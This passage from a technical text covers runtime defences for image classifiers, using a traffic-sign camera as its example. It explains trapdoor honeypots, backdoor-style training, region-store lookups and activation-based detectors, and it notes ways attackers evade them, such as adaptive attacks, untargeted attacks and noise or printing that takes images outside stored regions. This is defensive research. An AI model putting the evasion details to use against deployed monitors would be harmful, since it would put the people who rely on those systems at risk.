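The methods above search for weak regions that training left in the model. The model's owner can also plant weak regions where an attacker's search is likely to end, and flag the inputs that land there. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced this defence and called the planted weaknesses trapdoors. The idea comes from the honeypot, a decoy computer that security teams set up to attract intruders.

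The training technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker puts images with a small pattern and the same false label into the training data. The model learns to return that label whenever the pattern appears. A trapdoor works the same way, except that the model's owner chooses the pattern and can record how it changes the model's activations.

### Training a trapdoor

A trapdoor for the label "speed limit" consists of a pattern and a mask. The pattern has a colour value for every position in the image, and the mask sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the picture there. If *x* is the original value at one position, *m* the mask value and *δ* the pattern value, the new value is

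*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mδ*.

To protect a single label, Shan and colleagues used a square of 6 × 6 pixels in the bottom right corner, filled with random noise. The mask was 0.1 inside the square and zero elsewhere, so an original value of 100 under a pattern value of 250 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 250 = 115. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the square covers 108 of the 3,072 values.

The owner adds the pattern to randomly chosen training images, labels these copies "speed limit" whatever they show, and trains the model on them together with the clean images. Training minimises

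ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + λ · ℓ(*y<sub>t</sub>*, *F*(*x* + Δ)).

Here *F*(*x*) is the model's output, *y* the correct label, *y<sub>t</sub>* the protected label and *x* + Δ the image with the trapdoor added. The loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the wanted label, and λ sets the weight of the trapdoor relative to ordinary accuracy.

A common choice of loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the softmax value of the wanted label. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to "stop" for a clean stop sign, a loss of 0.11, but only 0.2 to "speed limit" for the trapdoored copy, a loss of 1.61. With λ = 1, nearly all of the total comes from the second term, so training mainly strengthens the trapdoor. Once the model assigns 0.97 to "speed limit" for the trapdoored copy, that loss falls to 0.03 and the clean image has more influence on training.

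The second term also draws attackers toward the trapdoor. An attacker who wants the label "speed limit" looks for a small change ε that minimizes ℓ(*y<sub>t</sub>*, *F*(*x* + ε)). Training has already made this loss low around the trapdoored images, so gradient descent is likely to end near them.

To protect every label, the owner plants a separate trapdoor for each one and adds up their losses in the second term. Shan and colleagues gave each label a distinct trapdoor pattern made of five small squares placed at random on the image.

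### Comparing activations with the signature

An attack does not have to reproduce the planted pattern, and often can't. In the experiments, PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels, but a trapdoor with a mask value of 0.1 can shift a value by about 25. The detector therefore compares activations instead of pixels.

After training, the owner runs many trapdoored images through the model and averages their activation vectors in the layer just before the output scores. This average is the trapdoor's signature, *S*. Suppose the layer has only three neurons, and three trapdoored images give the vectors (1, 7, 3), (3, 5, 3) and (2, 6, 3). The signature is then *S* = (2, 6, 3), which has length √(4 + 36 + 9) = 7.

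For a new frame with activation vector *a*, the detector computes the cosine similarity

cos(*a*, *S*) = *a*·*S* / (|*a*| |*S*|).

It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model gives all three of these frames the label "speed limit":

| Frame | Activation vector | *a*·*S* | \|*a*\| \|*S*\| | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign, near the trapdoor | (1, 2, 2) | 20 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.95 |
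| Genuine speed-limit sign | (6, 2, 3) | 33 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 0.67 |
| Altered stop sign, away from the trapdoor | (6, 3, 2) | 36 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags only the first frame. It misses the attack in the last frame, which exploits a different weakness in the model and produces activations much like those of a genuine speed-limit sign.

The owner sets the threshold using benign images. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the images' cosine similarities to the signature, so 50 out of 1,000 benign images would trigger a false alarm. Each label has its own signature and threshold. At run time, the model first labels the frame, and the detector then compares the frame with that label's signature only.

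### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor effective, with error μ, if adding it to any image that the model does not already label *y<sub>t</sub>* produces that label with a probability of at least 1 − μ. Their first theorem states that another alteration to an image also produces *y<sub>t</sub>* with at least this probability if the cosine between the activation vectors of the altered image and the same image with the trapdoor added is close to 1. The theorem does not specify how close to 1 the cosine has to be, and the proof treats the remaining difference as negligible.

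In practice, the owner plants the trapdoor using a limited set of images, and the attacker may start from different ones. The second theorem accounts for this with ρ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources of images assign to any event. The bound becomes 1 − (μ + ρ). If μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, an attack that resembles the trapdoor succeeds at least 92% of the time. Planting the trapdoor in a more varied set of images should make ρ smaller.

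Both theorems show that an attack resembling the trapdoor will succeed. A monitor relies on the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor, and Shan and colleagues say they do not prove this. The missed attack in the table above is consistent with both theorems. The claim that attackers will follow the trapdoors therefore rests on experiments.

### Results on four datasets

Shan and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs) and YouTube Face (faces of 1,283 people). They planted a trapdoor for every label and ran six attacks, each aimed at a chosen wrong label. The attacks were FGSM; PGD; CW and ElasticNet, which look for the smallest image change that produces the chosen label; BPDA, which targets defences that hide the model's gradients; and SPSA, which does not need those gradients. The attacker in these tests did not know about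 the trapdoors.

| Dataset | Detection rate across the six attacks, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Accuracy on clean images without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.1–100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| GTSRB | 95.6–98.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0–100% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube Face | 94.8–100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The 5% false-alarm rate is high for the sign camera because it would produce about 5,400 false flags an hour. At a 2% rate, the lowest detection rate fell to 88.3%.

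The trapdoors themselves seem to be responsible for these rates, because the same cosine measurement showed no clear difference between benign and adversarial images on a traffic-sign network without a trapdoor. At about the same false-alarm rate, three earlier detectors caught 45%, 67% and 89% of adversarial traffic-sign images on their worst attacks, compared with 96% for trapdoors.

For traffic signs, the error rate on clean images rises from 2.7% to 3.7%, which is over a third more misread signs, or about 126 more in the test set of 12,630. These extra errors occur on ordinary frames, whether or not anyone attacks the system. Shan and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is debatable for traffic signs.

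The extra training is modest. The traffic-sign and face networks needed 30 passes through the training data instead of 20, and the other two needed no extra passes. The face network was a ResNet-50 that took colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, the same size as the sign camera's frames. Planting regions therefore works on much larger models than PARADE could handle.

The protection comes entirely from the detector, because trapdoors do not make the model itself harder to fool. With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on the original models.

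### Keeping the detector secret

Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker may have the whole model, including its weights, but not the training data or the detector. This is reasonable for a company that runs the detector on its own servers. It is less reasonable for the sign camera, because every car sold would contain the detector, and anyone could buy a car and take it apart. Shan and colleagues propose resetting both the detector and the trapdoors if the detector leaks. A carmaker would then have to retrain the model and update the whole fleet.

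They also report that two attacks designed for this defence, which they developed with the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, effectively broke its basic version. To counter such attacks, they suggest planting several trapdoors per label and comparing only a small random subset of neurons, which the owner can change at any time without retraining. About 900 neurons drawn at random from the later layers of the traffic-sign network were enough to detect over 96% of ordinary attacks. In preliminary tests on handwritten digits, though, the specially designed attacks still succeeded up to about 40% of the time. An owner should therefore test trapdoors against adaptive attacks before relying on them against an adaptive attacker.

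### Attacks that accept any wrong label

All six attacks in the main experiments aimed at a particular label. An attacker who only wants the stop sign misread as something else can cross the nearest decision boundary, and there may be no trapdoor on the way. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that such untargeted attacks on models with a planted weakness rarely produced the planted label, although targeted attacks often did. Their models had a planted weakness for only one label. Planting one for every label provides a signature to check for any wrong label, but the attack may still have reached that label by another route.

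*Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020), from the same year as trapdoors, does address untargeted attacks. It uses the decoder of a digital watermark to add many artificial features, called attractors, to the function that an attack tries to optimise. The attractors steer the search either to a dead end or into a region that a detector can easily recognise. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the success rate of DeepFool, an untargeted attack, to 1.9%, while three other defences left it between 78.5% and 98.5%.

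### Later work on planted weaknesses

Few researchers seem to have taken up trapdoors as a run-time check. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists the 2020 design among miscellaneous techniques with specific applications. *Turning Swords into Shields* (Sun and Sun, 2026) presents the closest recent successor, SNARE, which is designed to counter attackers with full knowledge of the defence. SNARE puts the decoy weaknesses in a separate module that the owner adds to an existing model. Attacks on the combined model then tend to have recognisable features, and Sun and Sun report better results than existing defences on numerous benchmarks. Such a module would suit an owner who does not want to alter a working classifier.

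Most other recent work uses planted weaknesses for different purposes. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaced a classifier's output layer with one whose answers plant a backdoor in any copy that a thief trains on them. The backdoor worked 57% to 92% of the time, so the owner could use it to recognise a stolen model. *Trap-MID* (2024) uses trapdoors to defend against attempts to reconstruct a model's training data.

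*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a honeypot to keep other people's backdoors out of a model. A small side branch of a few layers was trained alongside the main network. A backdoor pattern that repeats across many images is easier to learn than the varied appearance of real objects, so the side branch learned it in the first few passes. Extra loss terms kept the two branches from learning the same things, and after training the owner could remove the side branch and the backdoor with it.

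That method might interfere with trapdoors. Trapdoored training images look just like poisoned ones, so the side branch would probably absorb the owner's trapdoors too. An owner who buys training data and wants both protections could train the clean model first, discard the branch, and plant the trapdoors in a second round of training.

### Planted signatures and computed regions

A trapdoor's signature covers every source image for its label, whereas a PARADE box covers only one source image and one wrong label. On a moving camera, the monitor can therefore compare every frame of an approaching stop sign with the same signature. Signatures also take less space than boxes. The layer before the output in Shan and colleagues' traffic-sign network has 512 neurons, so the signatures for all 43 labels contain 22,016 numbers in total. A single box for a 224 × 224 colour image contains 301,056 numbers,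 because it needs a lower and an upper bound for each value in the image.

But a signature only catches attacks that fall into the trapdoor. It may miss a replayed adversarial image that exploits a different weakness, while a box around that image will catch it. The cosine test also raises false alarms on a preset share of benign frames, whereas the model is wrong on every input inside a certified region.

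An owner who wants both trapdoors and computed regions should plant the trapdoors first, because planting them requires extra training, which changes the model's weights. On three of the datasets, Shan and colleagues tested adversarial images made for the original model on the version with a trapdoor, and at most 3% of them still produced the intended wrong label. Most regions computed for the original model would therefore probably be useless for the new one.

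## Checking an input against stored regions in time

Once the region store is full, the monitor must check whether each new frame lies inside any stored region. On the sign camera, it has at most 33 milliseconds per frame. The test for a single region is simple arithmetic, but the frames are large and there may be thousands of regions.

### The test for each kind of region

A frame is inside a box if each of its values lies between the box's lower and upper bounds for that value. Checking this takes two comparisons per value, or 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 for the whole frame.

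For a ball, the monitor computes one distance, from the frame to the centre of the ball. An L-infinity ball is a box with sides of equal length, so the monitor checks that no value in the frame differs from the matching value at the centre by more than the radius. For an L2 ball, it adds up the squared differences and compares the total with the squared radius.

To lie inside a polytope, the frame must satisfy an inequality, *a*·*x* + *b* ≥ 0, for each face. Checking each inequality takes a dot product, which means multiplying every pixel value by a coefficient and adding the results. An unsplit inner approximation has one such face for each label other than the stored one, so the check takes 42 dot products for a classifier with 43 traffic-sign labels.

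The table assumes one byte for each pixel value or bound and four bytes for each coefficient.

| Region | Most work for one frame | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 301,056 comparisons | 301 KB |
| Ball | 150,528 differences, squared and added for L2 | 151 KB |
| Polytope with 42 faces | 6.3 million multiplications | 25 MB |

A monitor can avoid most of the dot products by testing boxes first. The optional last step of PARADE, a method by Dimitrov and colleagues, produces a polytope that contains the proved box and lies within the starting box. Any frame outside the starting box is therefore outside the polytope, any frame inside the proved box is in it, and the monitor needs dot products only for the frames in between.

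One byte per bound is enough when pixel values are whole numbers. If a verifier proves a range from 101.3 to 105.8, the operator can store 102 and 105 without excluding any image in that range.

### Ten thousand boxes

At 301 KB each, 10,000 boxes take up about 3 GB. Checking one frame against all the bounds takes 3 billion comparisons. At 30 frames a second, the processor would have to make 90 billion comparisons and read 90 GB of bounds from memory every second.

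Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, because a single value outside its bounds proves that the frame is outside the box. Suppose an unrelated frame has a one-in-four chance of falling within the bounds at each value. On average, 2,500 of the 10,000 boxes remain after one value, 625 after two, and fewer than one after seven. The monitor tests about 10,000 / (1 − 1/4) ≈ 13,300 values instead of 1.5 billion.

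One in four is a cautious figure, since a perturbation budget of four grey levels limits each side of a box to 9 of the 256 levels. But the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the first few tests should use pixels from different parts of the picture.

A monitor should test the narrowest sides of the box first. The order of the tests matters most for a frame that closely resembles an image in the box. Suppose PARADE has fixed ten of the box's values at a single grey level, noise leaves each of them unchanged with a probability of one in five, and all the other values stay within their bounds. A monitor that tests the fixed values first needs 1.25 tests on average. If the ten are placed at random and the monitor goes through the picture row by row, it reaches the first one after about 13,700 values and needs about 17,100 tests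 on average.

Each box has different narrow sides, so the operator can store a short list of the positions and bounds of each box's 20 narrowest sides. A position takes three bytes and its two bounds take two more, so the lists for 10,000 boxes take 10,000 × 20 × 5 bytes = 1 MB, which is small enough for a processor's cache. The monitor fetches a box's full 301 KB only if the input lies within the bounds of all 20 listed sides.

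If the monitor waits for the classifier's label, it can also skip every certified region stored under a different label, because the frame cannot be in any of them. If the 10,000 regions are split evenly among 43 labels, this leaves about 233 to check.

Whether early stopping saves time can depend on how the data are laid out in memory. Kuffo, Krippner and Boncz (2025), in *PDX*, studied searches for the stored vectors nearest to a query. Such a search can reject a vector once its partial distance is too large, just as the monitor can reject a region once the input fails a test. Databases normally store each vector as a unit. PDX instead groups vectors into blocks and stores the first values of all the vectors in a block together, then all the second values, and so on. This lets the processor update 64 partial distances in one short loop. With the usual layout, two existing early-stopping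 methods were sometimes slower than a plain scan of all the vectors, but with PDX they regained a two- to sevenfold advantage.

Kuffo and colleagues also choose the order of the values for each query, starting where the query is furthest from the average of the stored vectors, because those differences increase the distance fastest. This exact search was on average 2.5 to 4 times faster than three widely used systems. Their longest vectors had 1,536 values, about a hundredth as many as a camera frame has.

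The savings also vary between queries. With one existing method, the median query on a collection of image features skipped 97.3% of the values, while the worst query on a collection of word vectors skipped 1.4%. Each camera frame must be checked by a deadline, so an operator should measure the slowest checks as well as the average.

### Indexes that give exact answers

An index organises the stored regions in advance so that the monitor can rule out many of them at once. Most indexes hold points, but boxes can be indexed by their centres. If no box extends more than four grey levels from its centre in any dimension, every box that contains the frame has its centre within an L-infinity distance of 4 from it. The monitor can therefore find all the centres within that distance and run the full test on those boxes only. Finding every stored point within a set distance of a new one is called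 fixed-radius near neighbour search.

A k-d tree splits the stored points into two groups by the value of one pixel, splits each group by another pixel, and so on. If the frame's value for a pixel is close to the split, the search must follow both branches. Gupta and colleagues give the query time as proportional to *d* · *n*<sup>1−1/*d*</sup> + *d* · *m*, for *n* stored points with *d* values each and *m* matches. For 10,000 points, *n*<sup>1−1/*d*</sup> is 100 in two dimensions and about 6,800 in 24. In 150,528 dimensions it is 9,999, so the tree saves almost no time over brute force, which compares the frame with every point.

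Sorting works better in high dimensions. Chen and Güttel (2022), in *Fast and exact fixed-radius neighbor search based on sorting*, reduce each stored point to a single score and sort the points by it. The score is *x*·*v*, where *x* is the point after subtracting the average of all points, and *v* is a vector of length one in the direction in which the points vary most. For any two points,

|*x*·*v* − *y*·*v*| ≤ ‖*x* − *y*‖,

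where the right-hand side is their L2 distance. Two points whose scores differ by more than the search radius must therefore be further apart than the radius. If the stored scores are 10, 40, 45 and 90, the frame's score is 43 and the radius is 5, only the second and third points can match. The search finds this range quickly because the scores are in order, and then computes the exact distances within it.

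To compute those distances faster, Chen and Güttel rewrite the test ‖*x* − *q*‖ ≤ *R* as

½ *x*·*x* − *x*·*q* ≤ ½ (*R*² − *q*·*q*).

The term ½ *x*·*x* does not depend on the query *q*, so it is computed once in advance, which saves about a third of the arithmetic.

In a test on 25,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing pictures with 784 pixels each, the method took an average of 7.8 milliseconds per query at the smallest radius. A well-optimised brute-force search took 44 milliseconds and a k-d tree took 146. The advantage depends on the data, because the score rules out few points if the points vary about equally in many directions. On two collections of vectors of equal length, the method was only 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as the optimised brute-force search.

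A camera frame has 192 times as many values as a Fashion-MNIST image. If the time per value stayed the same, a single processor thread would take about 0.6 seconds to search 10,000 stored frames, which is too slow to keep up with the camera.

The sorting method does not support L-infinity distance directly. However, as calculated earlier, a frame within four grey levels of a centre in L-infinity distance is also within about 1,552 of it in L2 distance. The monitor can therefore search for centres within that L2 radius and then apply the L-infinity test to the results, without missing any centre that would pass the test.

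Gupta and colleagues developed two other exact methods, both for L-infinity distance. The first uses a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for answering a yes-or-no question about a string of bits. They divide the range of each value into intervals as wide as the search radius, which splits the space into cells. The diagram records which cells contain stored points. With a radius of 4, the values 100 to 103 form one interval and 104 to 107 the next. Two points in the same cell are always close enough to match, but points in adjacent cells may not be. For example, 103 and 104 are one level apart, while 100 and 107 are seven apart. The method therefore checks adjacent cells with a brute-force search.

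This diagram would be enormous for whole frames. Each value falls into one of 256 / 4 = 64 intervals, which takes 6 bits to encode, so a frame of 150,528 values takes 903,168 bits. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of bits. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on pixels sampled from ImageNet images, decision diagrams were the slowest method as the number of pixels grew. They were the fastest when the radius was large on a dataset of 10.5 million records with a dozen values each.

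The second method splits each image's values among processor threads. Two images are within four grey levels in L-infinity distance only if they are within four levels at every value. Each of 16 threads can take 9,408 values and list the stored images that are within four levels at all of them. The monitor then keeps the images that appear in all 16 lists. This also works for boxes and introduces no errors. Adding threads eventually stops helping because combining the lists also takes time.

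### Approximate search and embeddings

An approximate search is faster because it checks only the stored vectors most likely to match. One common design groups the vectors into buckets. With 10,000 vectors in 100 buckets of equal size, the monitor compares the frame with the 100 bucket centres and then searches, say, the five nearest buckets. That takes 100 + 500 = 600 distance computations instead of 10,000. If the matching region is in any other bucket, the monitor misses it.

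Researchers measure such misses by recall, the share of the true results that the search returns. At a recall of 95%, a monitor would miss about 5% of the matches. An exact membership test on whatever the search returns prevents additional false alarms, but it cannot recover the misses. Recall is an average over test queries, and it may be lower for an attacker's images.

Other approximate methods estimate a distance from a sample of the values. Kuffo and colleagues describe one that rotates all the vectors at random and stops reading a vector once a statistical test indicates that a match is unlikely. On image features with 960 values, it skipped 96% of the values with a recall above 99%, but the search was only three times as fast because the tests take time. Approximate search software usually returns a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Chen and Güttel knew of no open-source approximate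 method for fixed-radius search, so an operator may have to adapt a nearest-neighbour method.

A more drastic way to save time is to compare embeddings instead of images. An embedding is a short vector that a separate network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar vectors. Gupta and colleagues used DINOv2, which produces 384 values per image. At four bytes per value, the vectors for 10,000 images take 15 MB, while the images themselves take 1.5 GB at one byte per pixel value.

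Comparing embeddings can cause both false alarms and misses. A harmless picture of a sign may have nearly the same embedding as a stored adversarial picture of that sign, so the monitor may flag it. A small change to the pixels may change the embedding a lot, so the monitor may miss a near copy of a stored image. A proof about a box of pixel values does not apply to embeddings. The monitor can use embeddings to pick candidate regions and then check the input's pixels against them, which removes these false alarms but not the misses.

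### Clemont, a monitor for conflicting labels

The most relevant measurements for a run-time lookup come from Clemont, Gupta and colleagues' tool for monitoring conflicting labels. It stores earlier inputs and their labels rather than adversarial regions.

Let *D*(*x*) be the classifier's output for input *x*, and let *d<sub>X</sub>* and *d<sub>Z</sub>* measure distances between inputs and between outputs. A sequence of inputs satisfies runtime input-output robustness if, for every two inputs *x* and *x*′ in it,

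*d<sub>X</sub>*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε implies *d<sub>Z</sub>*(*D*(*x*), *D*(*x*′)) ≤ δ.

An operator can set *d<sub>Z</sub>* to 0 for two identical labels and 1 for two different ones, with δ = 0.5. Suppose ε is four grey levels and an earlier frame received the label "stop". A new frame that differs from it by at most three levels and receives "speed limit" triggers an alarm. A frame that differs by six levels does not trigger one, whatever its label.

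This condition is weaker than the usual global robustness condition, which covers all possible inputs, so a run can finish without conflicts even if the classifier is not globally robust. A single conflict is enough to prove that the classifier is not globally robust.

Gupta and colleagues turn the task into a fixed-radius search by treating each image and its label as one point. The distance between two points is the distance between their images if the labels differ, and infinite if the labels match. The points within ε of the new one are exactly the earlier decisions that conflict with it. An operator with an ordinary index can get the same result by searching for images within ε of the new one and dropping those with the same label.

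Most indexes do not allow new points to be added cheaply, and rebuilding one after every input would take too long. Clemont therefore keeps older inputs in an index and new ones in a buffer. For each input, it searches the index and compares the input with everything in the buffer. When the buffer holds τ inputs, it moves them to the index and rebuilds it. The average cost per input is

*T*(τ) = [*f*(*n* + τ) + τ*g*(*n*) + Σ *h*(*i*)] / τ,

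where *n* is the number of inputs in the index, *f* the cost of rebuilding it, *g* the cost of searching it, and *h*(*i*) the cost of searching a buffer of *i* inputs, added up from *i* = 1 to τ.

Suppose a rebuild takes 5 seconds and each input in the buffer adds 0.01 milliseconds to a search. With τ = 1,000, rebuilding averages 5 milliseconds per input and searching the buffer averages another 5, on top of the index search. With τ = 100 or τ = 10,000, the two together take about 50 milliseconds per input. Even at τ = 1,000, the best setting, each rebuild takes as long as 150 camera frames, so it would have to run in the background.

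### What Clemont found, and how fast it was

Gupta and colleagues tested one weak and one strong model per dataset, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Values per input | 3,100 | 3,100 | 150,500 |
| Violation rate, weaker model | 0.948 | 0.344 | 0.767 |
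| Violation rate, stronger model | 0.196 | 0.316 | 0.186 |
| Time per input, brute force | 3.71 ms | 5.47 ms | 260 ms |
| Time per input, k-d tree | 6.09 ms | 32.04 ms | 7,730 ms |
| Time per input, k-d tree on 16 threads | 1.87 ms | 9.73 ms | 620 ms |
| Memory, brute force | 2.2 GB | 2.1 GB | 64 GB |

The original heading gives the violation rates as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions, so 0.948 means 94.8%, because standard attacks with a budget of 8/255 fool an undefended network nearly every time. The difference between the two CIFAR-100 models is small, probably because the weaker one comes from a study of robust training and already had some protection.

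On CIFAR images, brute force was fast enough for a camera with 30 frames a second. On ImageNet images, it took 260 milliseconds, the length of nearly eight frames. Splitting the k-d tree across 16 threads made it 12 times faster on ImageNet, but it was still slower than brute force. The sign camera would reach 10,000 stored inputs in under six minutes, and the history would keep growing.

The 64 GB of memory is much more than the images need. At one byte per value, 10,000 images take 1.5 GB, so a more compact program could probably run on a computer with less memory.

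With embeddings of 384 values, a brute-force search on 10,000 ImageNet images took 33 milliseconds per input and used 376 MB of memory. The search takes up all the time between two camera frames, but it is eight times faster than searching on pixels.

### What carries over to a fixed region store

The same search methods work for stored regions, and they are easier to use because the store changes only when the operator updates it. The monitor therefore needs no buffer and no index rebuilds during operation, and it is acceptable for the index to take hours to build. The ImageNet times are a rough guide to how long it takes to compare a frame with 10,000 stored balls without early stopping.

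The violation rates cannot be read as detection rates, because Clemont catches an altered image only if a close image with another label has already passed through the system. That was easy to arrange in test sequences, but a camera driven past an altered sign may never record the unaltered one. A region store can flag a known adversarial image the first time it appears. Of the two methods, only Clemont can flag a new one, and only if the unaltered image came first.

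Every conflict Clemont reports is real, but a match in a certified region is stronger evidence of an attack because the operator knows which label is wrong. Clemont still works after the model's weights change if it starts a new history, while certified regions need new proofs.

### Resizing, compression and camera noise

Exact membership in a region depends on every pixel value, and a frame's values change several times between the lens and the classifier. The monitor should therefore test the frame as the classifier receives it, after all resizing and rescaling, and the stored regions must be in the same form.

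Resizing can move an image out of a box even if the image looks the same. Suppose four neighbouring pixels with values 100, 104, 108 and 120 become one pixel in a smaller picture. A program that averages them produces 108, while one that keeps the first produces 100. The difference is twice the perturbation budget of four grey levels, so a copy of a stored adversarial image can fall outside its box if a different program resized it.

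JPEG compression has a similar effect. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding slightly changes pixels throughout the block, usually most near sharp edges, such as the lettering on a sign.

Camera noise is random, so its effect on exact membership follows from multiplying probabilities. If each value independently has a 99.99% chance of staying within its bounds, the chance that all 150,528 do is

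0.9999<sup>150,528</sup> ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. To reach 86%, each value would need a 99.9999% chance. Fixed values make this worse. If noise leaves a value unchanged one time in five, ten fixed values all survive with a probability of 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10 million.

The image may still fool the classifier after it leaves the box, because adversarial images often stay misclassified under noise. An exact membership check is therefore useful for digital files that reach the classifier unchanged, but it will miss nearly every adversarial image captured by a camera.

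### Adding a tolerance margin

The usual remedy is to add a margin, so that the monitor also flags frames slightly outside a region. The two-pixel example used earlier shows the effect. PARADE's box covered values of *x*<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 7, and the full range went up to 10. Raising the top of the box by one level at a time gives:

| Margin in grey levels | Images flagged | Adversarial images missed | Correctly labelled images flagged |
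|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 121 | 0 | 18 |

The first level of margin is the most useful because it adds nine adversarial images and only two correctly labelled ones, while the third adds one adversarial image and ten correctly labelled ones. The proof covers only the original box, so an operator has to find the right margin by testing.

The margin added to a stored box must be small enough to leave the unaltered source image outside. If a box allows values between two and four grey levels above the original at every pixel, a margin of two levels brings the original into the box, and the monitor would flag an ordinary picture of a stop sign. With a perturbation budget of four levels, the original is never more than four levels outside the box, so the margin has to be less than four levels.

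The monitor can also allow a certain number of values to fall outside their bounds. This helps if noise changes a few pixels a lot, but the monitor then needs more tests to reject a box. If it tolerates failures in 1% of the values, or 1,505, it can reject a box only at the 1,506th failure. With the one-in-four chance of passing used above, that takes about 2,000 tests per box, or 20 million for 10,000 boxes, compared with 13,300 for the same boxes under the strict rule.

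A monitor can avoid many of the false alarms by waiting for the classifier's label and flagging a frame in the margin only if that label matches the stored wrong label. In the two-pixel example, a margin of three levels would then catch all 103 adversarial images and flag none of the others. But the monitor could no longer stop a frame before classification. A very wide margin could also include genuine speed-limit signs, especially in dark or foggy frames where all signs look alike.

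Any fixed margin misses changes that exceed it. In tests with corruptions such as frost and fog, Gupta and colleagues found that heavier corruption usually led to fewer alarms, though not for contrast changes. They suspect that the heavily corrupted images fell outside the search radius, so the monitor no longer compared them with the originals. The same would happen to a known adversarial picture that someone prints and holds up to the sign camera. A margin wide enough to allow for even a one-pixel shift would also include the unaltered sign.

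## Detectors for inputs outside every stored region

A region store can only flag attacks that the operator has already found, so the monitor needs a detector for any others. Most detectors use one of five signals: the network's activations, the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the stability of the label when the image changes slightly, how typical the image is, or a physical measurement such as the processor's power use.

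### Comparing activations with boxes

Boxes can hold activation vectors as well as pixel values. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, build two kinds of box for each label. Good reference boxes enclose the activation vectors of images that the network labelled correctly, and bad reference boxes enclose those of images it labelled wrongly. At run time, the monitor looks up the new activation vector and returns one of three verdicts:

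- accept, if the vector is in a good box only
- uncertain, if it is in both a good box and a bad box
- reject, if it is in no good box

Wu and colleagues give an example with two neurons and five vectors. One box around all five would be mostly empty, because three vectors have a low first value and a high second value, and the other two have the reverse. They therefore group nearby vectors and draw a box around each group. One box runs from 0.1 to 0.2 on the first neuron and from 0.5 to 1.0 on the second. The other runs from 0.6 to 1.0 on the first and from 0.2 to 0.3 on the second. To measure the improvement, they divide the large box into 5 × 5 cells and find that the two small boxes touch only 7 of the 25.

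Suppose the wrongly labelled images produce a bad box from 0.15 to 0.5 on the first neuron and from 0.7 to 0.9 on the second. Four new frames would get these verdicts:

| Activation vector | In a good box | In the bad box | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.60) | Yes | No | Accept |
| (0.18, 0.80) | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| (0.40, 0.80) | No | Yes | Reject |
| (0.60, 0.80) | No | No | Reject |

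With the single large box, the monitor would accept the last frame, although it resembles none of the five originals. But if every group contained only one image, each box would be a single point and the monitor would reject almost every new frame. If the monitor returns many uncertain verdicts, the boxes may be too large, or the network may not separate its correct and incorrect answers well at that layer.

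Slight camera noise can push a familiar frame out of a tight box. To prevent this, the computer scientist Chih-Hong Cheng proposed a provably robust construction. For each training image, it computes the range of values each neuron can take when the input changes by up to a chosen distance, and it builds the box to cover that range. If a neuron has the value 0.50 for a training image but can range from 0.46 to 0.55, the box covers 0.46 to 0.55. The monitor is then guaranteed to raise no alarm for changes to a training image within that distance, as long as it checks the boxes for that image's label. The guarantee does not cover an altered stop sign that the network labels "speed limit", because the monitor checks it against the speed-limit boxes.

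Wu and colleagues designed their monitor for objects that the network was never trained on, and attacks are harder to detect. TERMon, described earlier, also checks values against normal ranges, and it missed most PGD images and nearly all FGSM images. A successful attack pushes the activations towards those of the wrong label, so they may look normal for that label.

A newer approach looks for inconsistencies between layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that such a detector caught 64% to 73% of adversarial images under an adaptive attack. In a test with a robustly trained classifier, the classifier was right on 55.9% of attacked images, and either the classifier was right or the detector raised a flag on 83.1%. The detector therefore caught only about 62% of the attacks that fooled the classifier, (83.1 − 55.9) / 44.1, compared with 73.0% of all attacked images.

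### Measuring the distance to the boundary

If an attacker stays within the perturbation budget ε, the altered image is at most ε away from the original, which has a different label. The altered image is therefore at most ε from a decision boundary, while ordinary images are often further away.

In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a detector that measures an image's robustness radius, the largest distance from the image within which every image gets the same label. A verifier can only check whether the radius exceeds a given value, so they find the radius by binary search between 0 and 0.256, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

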